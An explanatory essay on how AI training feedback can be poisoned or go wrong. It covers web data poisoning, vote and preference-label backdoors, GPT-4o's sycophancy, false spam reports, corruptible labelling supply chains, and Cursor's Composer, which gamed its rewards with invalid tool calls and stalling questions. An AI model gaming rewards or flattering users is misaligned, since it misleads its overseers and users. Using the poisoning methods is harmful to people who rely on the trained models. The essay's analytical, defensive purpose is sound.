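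### Poison Fountain

Some people now poison web pages as a protest. Poison Fountain, which launched in January 2026, gives website owners links to faulty text and code to hide in their pages for crawlers to find. Its organisers say they want to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems", which they regard as a threat to humanity, and promise a practically endless supply of poisoned data. According to Futurism, an anonymous member told The Register that the people behind it work for major American AI companies. Futurism noted that it was unclear how many sites would join in or how easily AI companies could filter the material out.

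Better evidence came in November, when Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) published *Anti-AI in the Wild*. They checked samples of Poison Fountain's code by hand and found that 66.5% had real defects, such as invented facts or broken logic. They then ran the code through a public pipeline that developers use to clean training code, and 93.6% of it passed, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. The pipeline evidently checks the form of the code and not whether it is correct.

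They found a similar result with crawler tarpits, programs that trap a crawler in an endless maze of generated pages. A trivial punctuation change raised the share of tarpit text that survived cleaning from 16.4% to 91.9%. Common Crawl already held 564 documents from three poisoning and tarpit addresses that people had mentioned on Reddit, and one tarpit page had reached FineWeb, a published training set.

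These figures show that the material reaches the data, but not that it harms a model. Although 564 is more than the 250 documents in Souly's experiment, those documents all taught the same response to the same trigger. Poison Fountain's samples contain many different mistakes, and each competes with a lot of correct code on the same subject. So far, the effect on large models is probably too small to notice. A coordinated group that repeated one false claim about an obscure subject would be more worrying.

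Poisoning is also less common than the publicity suggests. In Reddit posts, Zhang and colleagues identified 3,312 anti-AI actions that people had discussed or reported taking, and only 4.6% involved data poisoning. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* suggests that specialised systems in hospitals and banks may be more exposed than the big chatbots, because they often learn from narrower datasets with fewer checks. That is plausible, since *G* is smaller in a small dataset, but the article gives no measurements.

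News reports often confuse training-data poisoning with influence on search results. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit group whose members posted that Donald Trump had died of rabies, which the AI summary on the search engine DuckDuckGo then repeated for a while. Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who published an invented ranking of hot-dog-eating reporters and saw leading chatbots repeat it within 24 hours. That is far too fast for retraining, despite the post's title, so the chatbots almost certainly found the page through a web search. The DuckDuckGo summary also seems to have drawn on search results. This kind of influence bypasses training and stops when the page disappears from the search results, though the same page may still reach a training set months later.

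### Teaching a fact by voting

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that the limits on how much a user can influence a chatbot by voting on its replies offer less protection than they seem to. Voters seem to have much less influence than people who publish text, because other users' votes should dilute theirs, they can't write the replies, and many researchers have thought that training on votes changes a model's tone more than its knowledge.

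In the experiments, the attacker chooses only the prompt and the vote. The attacker asks the model to pick at random between a true statement and a false one, and votes for the reply when it gives the false one. In the simplest test, the false statement is that an invented animal called a wag exists.

The attacker asks for a random choice so that the model makes the false statement about half the time, which gives the attacker plenty of false replies to vote for while each vote still has an effect. If the model never made the statement, there would be nothing to vote for, and if it always did, the vote would teach it almost nothing, much as the spam filter's step η(*y* − *p*) shrinks to zero when *p* already matches the label. Strong models go along with the request. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, gave the false statement 43% of the time. Hillel and colleagues didn't train GPT-5 on any votes,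 so this shows only that an attacker could get the replies.

A vote can teach a model a fact because it applies to the whole reply. Training makes all the words of an approved reply more likely, including the ones that state the claim, and the procedure doesn't separate tone from content. The model then carries the change over to other prompts about the same subject. This worked better when the attacker ended the prompt with an ordinary question, such as what a wag is.

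Hillel and colleagues trained Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 2,000 examples, 200 of them poisoned and the rest ordinary feedback. They then asked it to choose between a true and a false statement, without the random game. It chose the false statement about the invented animal 5% of the time before the attack and 51% afterwards, or 65% when the attack prompts had included the ordinary question. In a comparison where the attacker could also write the replies, the figure rose to 97%. The model's score on a short test of general knowledge hardly changed, so a routine check of its abilities wouldn't have revealed the attack.

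Hillel and colleagues also tested false financial news, such as a sudden fall in share prices. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones, the model chose the false headline 73% of the time, against 34% with no poisoning. They think the clean examples did little to protect the model because they were about other things and didn't counter the false claim. The earlier point about *G* applies here too, since honest users of a chatbot hardly ever vote on claims such as whether wags exist.

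With two options, a model that guesses at random is wrong half the time, so the rise from 5% to 51% means that the model stopped preferring the truth, not that it came to prefer the falsehood. Only the 65% figure is clearly above chance.

Answers to open questions were also much harder to influence. When Hillel and colleagues asked what a wag was, the model went back to its original answer, even when 40% of 5,000 training examples were poisoned. The same was true of the false news. In a preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, more than a single user of a real product could easily supply, 16% of open answers contained the false claim.

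Computer code was the exception. The attackers voted for code that skipped a standard security check when connecting to a website, and after 200 poisoned examples the model left out the check in 60% of its open answers. Hillel and colleagues suggest that strengthening a model's existing habit is easier than teaching it a new fact. If that is right, the more realistic danger from votes is a change in the model's default behaviour, because its training data already contains examples of most harmful defaults.

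The training method mattered too. The main results come from KTO, which learns from single thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. Under DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse replies, the figures for the invented animal were only 11% on the two-choice test and 5% on open questions. Hillel and colleagues describe the effects as comparable, but 11% is far below the 51% under KTO. They tested only models with about 7 billion parameters, and they note that commercial systems may have safeguards they couldn't examine. The experiments are good evidence that votes can change more than style, but rather weak evidence about how easily someone could do this to a product like ChatGPT.

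The experiments affect how the designer of the chat service in the first section should label the log. The model's reply should have the same trust level as the prompt, because a stranger's prompt determined what the reply could be and the same stranger then approved it. A pipeline that assigns trust by author would instead treat the reply as the provider's own text, since the model wrote it. The training job also needs a record that the prompt and the vote came from one person. Different people handle the votes that a company pays for, but a dishonest labeller could reward a false claim in much the same way.

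### When honest votes mislead

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and withdrew it within days. The new version had become sycophantic without anyone attacking it. It flattered users and also endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals, each of which scores replies differently. The update discussed there added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

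A small example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Suppose the main signal scores an accurate reply 0.9 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' votes score them 0.4 and 0.9:

| Weight given to votes | Accurate reply | Flattering reply | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.6 | Accurate |
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.05 | Accurate |
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.5 | Flattering |

The main signal is the same in all three rows, and the accurate reply still loses in the last one. Calculating each contributor's share of training weight wouldn't have revealed the problem, because millions of users each had a small influence in the same direction.

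Before the launch, OpenAI tried the new model on a small number of users and judged it by their votes, their preferences between pairs of replies and how much they used the product. The results were good, as were those of the company's standard tests, but none of the standard tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the positive results from users, a decision it later called wrong.

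So the same population supplied both the training signal and an important part of the check. The individuals may have been different, but they were all judging whether they liked a reply at the moment they read it. A model trained on that judgment will tend to do well when the company tests for it again. The spam filter's test set has the same fault, but misleading its launch check took a campaign of false reports, while ordinary honest votes were enough at OpenAI.

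On a diagram, this appears as two flows from one external entity, one to the training job and one to the launch check. A designer who finds that pattern should ask which other evidence could stop a launch. OpenAI had such evidence from its expert testers, whose judgement didn't depend on the votes, but gave it less weight. It has since said that concerns like theirs can block a launch even when user tests look good.

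Votes can still be useful to companies. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and user feedback helped it spot the problem in the two days after the launch. The votes may not have been the only cause, because the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment. It hasn't published the weights of the signals, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the change came from the votes.

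### False reports at Gmail

Mail providers have dealt with hostile feedback for much longer. Elie Bursztein, who led research on abuse at Google, wrote in *Attacks against machine learning* (2018) that some of the most advanced spam groups regularly tried to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting large amounts of spam as "not spam". Google saw at least four large campaigns of this kind between late November 2017 and early 2018.

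This is strong evidence that people use the route, because it comes from the company that received the reports. It is less informative about the damage, because Bursztein calls the campaigns attempts and doesn't say how many accounts took part or whether any spam got through as a result. Gmail also combined several classifiers with a system that tracks senders' reputations, so shifting one classifier might not have been enough to get spam into the inbox.

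The invented mail provider has only one filter, and attacking it is attractive because it takes relatively few accounts. Suppose a spammer sends a new advert to 10,000 people. The filter puts it in their spam folders, and 8,000 of them delete it unread. Label inference turns those deletions into "spam" labels with a total weight of 2,000. Few honest people press "report spam" on the advert, because they never see it in their inbox. The spammer also sends 20 copies to each of 101 accounts of their own and marks them all "not spam", which adds a weight of 2,020 against the "spam" labels. If the advert's wording is distinctive enough, the filter's estimate falls just below 0.5 the next morning. The 101 accounts are about a tenth of the number needed to outweigh the newsletter.

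The success may not last, though, because honest users start to report the advert once it reaches their inboxes. If it goes to 50,000 people and 5% of them report it, their 2,500 reports outweigh the spammer's 2,020, even if the spammer repeats the attack that night.

Attackers can also falsely report a legitimate sender, such as a newsletter, as spam. If they succeed, the newsletter goes to the spam folder, where the filter's feedback loop reinforces the mistake. False "not spam" reports from spammers are probably more common, but a successful attack on a legitimate sender is likely to do more lasting harm. A provider that looks only for false "not spam" reports would miss these attacks.

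Bursztein calls this second kind of attack "feedback weaponization" and warns that people will use any feedback mechanism against legitimate users and content. One example was a black-market post on how to use Google to take out a competitor. In 2017, users of the forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings to push down CNN's app. Attackers also gave fake likes to innocent people's posts, either to hide their own activity or to get those people punished. An investigator who finds a batch of false records therefore can't assume that whoever benefits from them is responsible.

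More recent evidence comes mostly from social media. Zhang and colleagues found that supporters and opponents of AI on Reddit both use reporting, voting and copyright-detection tools against each other. Their evidence comes from what people wrote about these actions, so it shows that mass reporting is still a familiar tactic, but not how often it succeeds or whether the reports were used to train any model. If a platform does train on reports, each campaign could affect both the reported post and the model's later decisions about similar posts.

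## Paid labellers and the companies that supply them

A company that doesn't trust votes and reports from the public can pay people to label its data. The mail provider pays 50 labellers and gives each of their labels ten times the weight of a user's report. This weighting is reasonable if the provider knows who the labellers are and can check their work. But many AI developers get their labellers through other companies, which can make it hard to find out who did the labelling.

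### From the client to the label store

The spam filter's diagram has a single rectangle for paid labellers. If the provider hired them through a supplier, that rectangle would hide several steps. The provider sends its questions and instructions to the supplier, which recruits workers and gives them items to label on a platform. A worker answers, perhaps with help from a tool or an AI model. A reviewer accepts, corrects or rejects the answer, and the platform saves the result in a label store. The provider then gets a copy from the store.

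| Part of the chain | Influence on the labels | What the client usually sees |
|---|---|---|
| Client | Writes the instructions and decides how to combine answers | Its own decisions |
| Supplier | Chooses whom to hire, what to pay and which work to reject | Finished labels and the supplier's quality figures |
| Platform | Decides which account gets which item | Account numbers, if the contract requires them |
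| Worker | Picks the label, and sometimes writes the question or the answer | The label, but rarely the person |
| Tool or model the worker uses | Suggests an answer, which the worker may copy | Usually nothing |
| Reviewer | Changes labels and can get workers removed | The final label, and sometimes the original |
| Label store | Holds every label, so anyone with write access can change them all | The delivered copy |

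*他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), a 2026 Chinese feature from 凤凰网, describes part of this chain through a contractor it calls Katya. She answered one company's advert and ended up working for another, Mercor, which supplies training data to AI developers. She wrote questions that people might ask a chatbot, ideal answers to them, and detailed criteria for judging other answers. Workers further down the chain then reviewed the results. Managers spoke only of "the client" and never told her whose model the work was for.

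A criterion can have more influence than a label, because developers may use it to score answers that its writer never sees. Instructions have even more influence, because all the labellers on a project follow them. In 2025 Scale AI, another large supplier, kept clients' project files in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open, according to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*. The files included at least seven confidential manuals for Google's projects, and outsiders could edit some of the documents. If somebody had reversed a rule in a manual, every careful labeller would have made the same mistake, and comparing their answers wouldn't have revealed it. There is no public report of such an edit.

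### Majority votes

The usual protection against a bad labeller is to give each item to several people and keep the majority's answer. Suppose each labeller is corrupt with probability *q*, the corrupt ones all give the same wrong answer, the honest ones are always right, and the platform assigns items at random. With three labellers, the wrong answer wins if two or three are corrupt, which has probability 3*q*²(1 − *q*) + *q*³. For *q* = 0.1, this is 0.028.

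| Chance that a labeller is corrupt | One labeller | Three labellers | Five labellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 2.8% | 0.86% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 21.6% | 16.3% |

Extra labellers help a lot when corruption is rare and much less when it is common. When the corruption rate is above 0.5, they make things worse. They also reduce the number of messages that can be labelled. With three labels per message, the mail provider's 20,000 labels a night would cover only about 6,700 messages.

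The calculation fails if labellers can choose their items. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside 'Project Lily'* that OpenAI's contractors on the project, who rate ChatGPT's replies to real users' prompts, pick their tasks from a dashboard. This poses little risk if only one person can take each item. But suppose five of the mail provider's 50 labellers work together, and the labelling tool lets several people pick the same message. Their 2,000 labels a night could supply two of the three labels on 1,000 messages of their choice, giving them control of 15% of the messages instead of 2.8%.

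It also fails if one person has several accounts. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in accounts on Scale AI's platform Outlier. Outlier pays according to local wages, so people in poorer countries buy or rent accounts registered in richer ones. They use services that make them appear to connect from a home in the right country. One dealer claimed to prepare ten false accounts for work every day, and a man who managed a team in Kenya said Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts.

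These figures come from people who were selling something or looking for work, and some of the sellers were frauds. AlgorithmWatch's reporters paid one seller $100 and never got an account. Outlier replied that every contributor must pass an identity check and that it investigates suspicious accounts. The trade in accounts is still a problem for majority voting. A dishonest person with one account can never outvote two honest colleagues, but if the same person ran 15 of the mail provider's 50 accounts, they would have a majority on about 21% of messages and would look to the provider like 15 different workers.

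When accounts are rented, the client mainly loses the ability to tell how many separate people it is relying on. The labels aren't necessarily bad. One of the workers told AlgorithmWatch that poor work gets accounts suspended, which is a good reason to be careful.

Different people can also give the same answer because they asked the same chatbot. In *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), contractors on OpenAI projects said suppliers had dismissed colleagues for using AI, and one said it happened "all the time". Mercor, which employed two of them, said its contracts prohibit the practice and it removes anyone it catches.

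Suppose a model mislabels 10% of messages, and labellers working alone also mislabel 10%, with errors independent of the model's and of each other's. The majority label from three labellers working alone would be wrong on 2.8% of messages. If all three always copied the model, the majority would be wrong on 10%. If each copied it half the time, at random, the majority would be wrong on 6.4%, even though each labeller would be as accurate as before. Copying would also make the labellers agree more often, so a client that measures quality by agreement would think the work had improved.

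Reviewers don't have a reliable way to spot copied answers. An internal document that Cox obtained tells them not to use AI-detection software, because it doesn't work well enough, and to look instead for patterns such as repetitive wording or very fast work. For multiple-choice labels, which have no wording to examine, *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the client get the model's answers itself and check whether two workers agree more than those answers would explain. Workers who read the message should sometimes agree with each other where the model is wrong, while those who only copied have no other reason to agree. The method detected low-effort cheating in real datasets, but it would presumably be much weaker against workers who coordinate false answers.

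### Estimating each labeller's reliability

A plain majority treats a careful labeller and a careless one alike. In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate how reliable each person is without knowing any of the right answers:

1. Take the majority's answer as a first guess for each item.
2. Compare each labeller's answers with these guesses to estimate how often they mistake spam for good mail, and good mail for spam.
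3. Work out the probability of each answer again, giving more weight to the labellers who seem more reliable.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

In the simplest case, a labeller who is right 90% of the time multiplies the odds of their answer by 0.9/0.1 = 9. One who is right 60% of the time multiplies them by only 1.5. The better labeller therefore outvotes five labellers who are right 60% of the time, whose combined factor is 1.5⁵, or about 7.6.

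Dawid and Skene's method works well against labellers who are consistently unreliable. *Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation* (2023) added simulated spammers to real answers until half the labels were malicious. Simple majority voting became less accurate, while Dawid and Skene's method remained accurate.

Weighting labellers by measured accuracy can give the most influence to an attacker who works honestly for months in order to lie later. Platforms often mix in test items whose answers the client already knows, but the message an attacker wants to mislabel is unlikely to be one of them, and lying on 4 messages out of 400 lowers measured accuracy by at most one percentage point. Suppose five people label a new phishing message. Two are colluding and have a measured accuracy of 95%, while the other three are honest and have 85%. Multiplying the labellers' odds of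 being right gives 19 × 19 = 361 for the colluders' answer and about 182 for the honest one. The false label wins, though a plain majority vote would have rejected it.

### Planting a trigger through preference labels

Rando and Tramèr's *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023) is the standard early experiment on poisoned preference data. In its hypothetical attack, a labeller writes harmful requests, adds a secret word to each, and marks the more harmful of two replies as the better one. The labeller aims to create a backdoor that makes the final chat model comply with any request containing the word.

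Rando and Tramèr simulated this on a public dataset of about 42,500 comparisons, using Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They first trained a reward model, a separate model that learns to score replies. Without poisoning, the smaller reward model preferred the safer reply in about 73% of test pairs. After they poisoned 0.5% of the data, or 212 comparisons, it preferred the safer reply in only 42.5% of pairs that contained the secret word. Its accuracy on ordinary pairs didn't fall, so a routine test would have missed the change.

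The final chat model was much harder to corrupt. Corrupting it took about 5% of the data, or roughly 2,100 comparisons, but 3% was enough if the attacker concentrated on one harmful topic or the developer ran the last stage of training twice.

The reward model learns directly from the pairs that the attacker labelled. The chat model then learns by a method called PPO, in which it writes replies and the reward model scores them. The attacker has supplied some of the prompts but doesn't control the replies or the scores. To learn the bad behaviour, the chat model must often produce a harmful reply to a prompt containing the secret word and get a high score for it. More poisoned comparisons make the reward model more confident and put more prompts with the secret word into the PPO stage. Rando and Tramèr also suspect that the method tolerates bad labels because honest labellers disagree so often.

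They assumed that one person writes the prompt and ranks the replies, that the developer uses the same prompts in both stages, and that nobody checks the labels. The first assumption fits only some jobs. A Project Lily contractor rates replies to prompts that ChatGPT users wrote, so the contractor can't insert a secret word. Someone who also writes the questions, as Katya did, would be better placed to insert one.

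A person with several accounts can supply a larger share of the data. Some OpenAI projects have more than 10,000 contractors, according to a document that Cox saw. If 10,000 accounts contributed equally, each would supply 0.01% of the data, and a person with 40 accounts would supply 0.4%. That is close to the 0.5% that corrupted the reward model.

### Preference poisoning since 2023

Newer work has mostly studied DPO, which doesn't use a reward model. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, asked which labels an attacker should reverse in an existing dataset. They assume a simple log-linear model, which describes each reply by a fixed list of numbers and learns a weight for each. They also assume the attacker knows the whole dataset and has a particular target model in mind.

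In such a model, reversing a label changes the training step by the same amount at every stage of training. The spam filter has the same property, because its step η(*y* − *p*) is η larger for a "spam" label than for a "not spam" label, whatever *p* is. For a comparison, the change is β times the difference between the two replies' lists of numbers, where β is a constant the developer sets. The attacker therefore needs a set of comparisons whose changes add up to the required total. Each change has a length of at most 2β, so a total of length *L* requires at least *L*/(2β) reversed labels.

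Finding the smallest set of comparisons to reverse is very hard in general, but Yang and colleagues give two methods that work in some cases. In one test, they chose seven of 50 real comparisons to reverse and calculated the target from those seven. Both methods found exactly those seven. The model trained on the altered data was about 19 times closer to the target than to the model trained on clean data. Because the researchers built the target from seven reversals, the test shows that the search works, but not that reversing 14% of the labels would achieve whatever an attacker wanted.

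They also prove that no attack with a given number of reversals can succeed if each comparison has a small enough effect and the effects point in sufficiently different directions. Large language models aren't log-linear, and the effect of a reversal on them generally changes during training. The attacker they describe also knows far more than an ordinary labeller, and is more like an intruder who has copied a supplier's label store.

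In October, the same researchers proposed a defence in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026). The developer estimates the largest number of labels an attacker could have reversed and removes that many comparisons, starting with those whose reversal would have the biggest effect. The developer doesn't need to identify the false labels. But the two replies differ most in these comparisons, so removing them changes what the model learns even if there was no attack. A gentler version gives them less weight instead. Removal helped most when the attacker had mainly targeted the same comparisons.

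Experiments on language models give very different figures for how much data an attacker must poison. *SAFER* (2025) cites earlier work in which poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons planted a harmful backdoor under DPO. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), poisoning 10% taught a model to rank hostile statements about AI above neutral ones, but this carried over only partly to the answers it wrote. Rando and Tramèr's two models showed a similar gap. The method in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) can turn an existing attack into one that reverses fewer labels with the same effect on the reward model, so such figures aren't minimums.

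Part of the explanation may be whether the attacker has also poisoned other training data. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) also tampered with the ideal answers that developers train on before they use comparisons. They poisoned about 22 (0.5%) of the 4,500 examples that teach a model to refuse harmful requests, and clean preference training afterwards made the backdoor seem to disappear. But when they also poisoned up to 1% of the comparisons with the same trigger, the attack worked nearly every time under DPO. When they poisoned only the comparisons, full success required poisoning 2% of them. Under PPO, poisoning 5% of the comparisons had almost no effect alone, but the attack succeeded once they also poisoned 2% of the refusal examples.

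This also makes Rando and Tramèr's 5% harder to interpret, because they included the poisoned data in that earlier stage for simplicity. They state that their attack works without doing so, and the two experiments used different models and triggers, so the results don't flatly contradict each other. The practical lesson for a client is to test the model after all the stages together, because a developer who buys ideal answers from one supplier and comparisons from another might test each delivery separately and find nothing wrong with either.

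Training data can still be poisoned when developers avoid preference labels by using tasks whose answers a program checks, such as mathematics. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) planted a trigger by adding a small amount of poisoned data to this kind of training.

### Spam and a breach at two suppliers

The best-known case of bad labelling comes from Bulba Experts, a Scale AI programme that trained Google's systems. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarises internal documents that Inc. magazine published in 2025. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contractors flooded the programme with gibberish, false information and text from chatbots. Many lacked the degrees the work required. A former manager said that another team once sent over 800 spammers, and that there weren't enough staff to catch them all.

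Some spammers who were caught returned by disguising their location. Reliability estimates are tied to accounts rather than people, so a spammer with a new account starts with a clean record. Scale AI called the story inaccurate and said it removed spam before anything reached customers. Nobody outside the companies can tell how much spam got through, or whether it affected a Google model.

The break-in at Mercor began with LiteLLM, a free tool that connects programs to AI services. In spring 2026, a group called TeamPCP hid password-stealing code in the tool. Mercor confirmed that it was one of thousands of companies affected, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*. Another group, Lapsus$, claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of data, including database records. Meta paused its work with Mercor, according to TechRepublic's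 *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026), and contractors whose personal data had leaked went to court.

All of this concerns stolen information, and there is no public evidence that anyone altered a label. But a stolen password may let its holder change data as well as read it. A client in Meta's position should ask whether the intruders could have changed the stored labels, and whether it still has a copy of them from before the break-in.

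### Carelessness and sabotage

Most of the documented misconduct was meant to earn more money or save effort. The Bulba spammers wanted to be paid without doing the work, and people who rent accounts want higher wages. One contractor who lost a job for using AI told Cox, "I just needed a little boost", and described feeling no joy in the work.

Pay and conditions probably contribute to this. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on US data workers, lists low wages, time pressure, inadequate training and unclear evaluation among their complaints. In *The Meta-Scale AI Partnership*, the sociologist Antonio Casilli accuses Scale AI of deliberately giving people tasks that didn't match their skills to justify low pay. Katya's first project ended without warning a few days after she joined. When Mercor offered her another, she signed on a Sunday evening,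 had an induction 45 minutes later and worked until she had to sleep. Tired or badly matched workers would plausibly make more mistakes, but none of these accounts measures how many more.

One contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, told Cox that they sometimes chose the worst reply on purpose to sabotage the training, and at other times chose at random. Slashdot's *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired For Using AI To Train the AI* (2026) quotes the contractor as doubting that this made much difference, since hundreds of others were rating replies too.

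The doubt is probably justified. Suppose 90% of honest labellers prefer reply A to reply B. The reward model should then score A higher by ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.20, under the formula for preference data. If a tenth of the labellers start choosing at random, A's share falls to 86% and the score gap to 1.82. If that tenth always choose B instead, A's share falls to 81% and the gap to 1.45. Sabotage narrows the gap about twice as much as indifference, but the model still learns that A is better.

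The contractor's account is anonymous and unconfirmed, and it doesn't identify a damaged model. It describes general sabotage, not an attempt to plant a secret word or promote a particular claim. No labeller is publicly known to have tried a targeted attack like Rando and Tramèr's. That is only mildly reassuring, because their poisoned models passed ordinary tests, and a client that sees only finished labels would be unlikely to notice such an attack.

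## Behavioural telemetry and automatic retraining

Paid labellers know that their answers will train a model, but a mail user who deletes a message unread probably doesn't know that the deletion becomes a "spam" label. The mail provider gets 1,600,000 labels a night from user behaviour, four times as many as from crowd reports. Users state an opinion when they vote on or report a message, but when they delete one unread, the judgement that it is spam comes from the provider's rule.

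### Labels that nobody meant to give

A sender can exploit such a rule without creating fake accounts. Suppose label inference also labels a message "not spam" when the user opens it and does nothing else. A spammer sends an advert with the subject line "Problem with your delivery" to 10,000 inboxes. Of the recipients, 4,000 open and close it, 2,000 delete it unread, and 400 report it.

The openings have a total weight of 1,000, and the deletions and reports have a total weight of 500 + 400 = 900. If the advert's wording is distinctive, the filter's estimate settles at 900/1,900, or about 0.47, and the next copies also go to the inbox. Nobody gave false feedback, but most of the 4,000 people who taught the filter to accept the advert were probably annoyed by it.

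Coding assistants learn from behaviour too. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with built-in AI, trains its completion model, Tab, on whether programmers accept the code it suggests. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program gives each action a score, called a reward, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 when Tab shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, showing a suggestion earns on average:

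0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

Showing it is therefore better than showing nothing only when *p* is above 25%. The programmer presses a key only to get on with the work, and the rule turns that key press into a reward.

The same numbers can be used to estimate how many acceptances an attacker would need. Suppose programmers accept an insecure suggestion 100 times out of 1,000. Its total reward is 100 × 0.75 − 900 × 0.25 = −150, so training discourages it. If the attacker's accounts accept it another 200 times, the total rises to zero, and any further acceptances make training favour it. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, so 200 is a negligible share of the data. As with the newsletter, the attacker only has to outweigh the genuine data on the same subject. However, the attacker can accept only suggestions that Tab offers, and the real reward is more complicated than this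 one.

After training this way, Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted roughly as many suggestions as before and saw fewer unwanted ones.

Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next step. Its training method works properly only on data from the current version, so each update must reach users before the next one can begin. This pressures a company to retrain quickly, which leaves less time to examine the data.

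### Composer's five-hour loop

Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, a model that carries out whole coding tasks by reading files, editing them and running commands. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe the loop:

1. The editor records how users respond to Composer's work.
2. Cursor's servers collect billions of tokens from these interactions and turn the responses into rewards.
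3. A training job adjusts the model's weights.
4. Cursor tests the new version for serious regressions.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases it, and users' responses to it supply the next round.

The whole cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day. Cursor measured the gains for Composer 1.5 by comparing versions on live users. The share of edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%.

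These are modest improvements, and Cursor gives no sample sizes. The loop also bases its rewards on the same sort of behaviour, such as whether edits stay in the code and whether users send dissatisfied messages, so the comparison partly repeats the training signal, much as OpenAI's user trials of GPT-4o did. Cursor has some independent evidence from tests such as CursorBench. Its tasks come from Cursor's own engineers' coding sessions, according to the company's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), so ordinary users can't easily influence them. But a broad test like this would probably miss a change that affected only one obscure code library.

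### Two ways to avoid a bad score

The loop went wrong at least twice. Composer makes tool calls, which are structured requests to do things like read a file or run a command. In one case, Cursor initially discarded training examples that contained an invalid call, so failures with invalid calls never earned a negative reward. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

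Training encouraged broken calls, even though none ever earned a positive reward, because it discarded the examples that contained them. Suppose success earns 1, failure earns −1, and Composer has a 20% chance of completing a task. A proper attempt earns −0.6 on average, so training makes attempts less likely. Since the probabilities of all possible actions must add up to 1, other actions become more likely, including the broken call, which training never discourages. Discarding an example therefore has the same effect as giving it a reward of zero. Cursor had deliberately used a zero reward in Tab to keep the model quiet when it had nothing useful to offer, but in Composer the same incentive came from a data-cleaning rule. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls and counting them as negative examples.

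In the other failure, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and a reply that only asked a question had no edits to penalise. Cursor wanted it to ask when a request was ambiguous, but a quirk in the reward kept the incentive to ask from ever reversing. The share of replies with edits fell steeply until Cursor noticed the drop in its monitoring and changed the reward.

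Both faults came from the incentives Cursor had given the model, not from an outside attack. They show that a rule for selecting training data is also a way to influence training. The rule against invalid calls looked like routine cleaning and let no false records into the training set, but it changed what the model learned. A diagram should therefore note beside such a rule who or what can cause it to drop a record, which in Composer's case included the model itself.

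Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder for a model to get away with among real users than in a simulation, because users who want their work done will object. This holds only if the objections reach the training job. Cursor threw away the examples with broken calls, and any sign of annoyance was lost with them. Simulated training has similar problems, though. While training Composer 2 in simulated coding sessions, Cursor saw the model leave long passages of reasoning in code comments or stop using any tool but the terminal. Cursor sometimes added rewards to correct such habits.

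### What an outsider could do through the same loop

A hostile user could keep Composer's insecure edits and complain about its secure ones. In experiments by Hillel and colleagues, a model learned from users' votes to leave out a security check, and ordinary editing behaviour might have the same effect without any votes. People who have never used Cursor could also influence training, because Composer reads the files in a project, and programmers often download code that strangers wrote. Under the old rule, a file that provoked invalid tool calls could have kept the resulting failures out of training.

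None of this is known to have happened, and changing Composer's general behaviour would be difficult because Cursor trains on billions of tokens at a time. It needs such large batches because the signal is noisy. But Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, where each person would supply a much larger share of the data, such as 0.5% in a company with 200 programmers who contribute equally. Cursor also expects users to delegate longer tasks and respond less often, judging a complete result each time, so a false response might have more influence.

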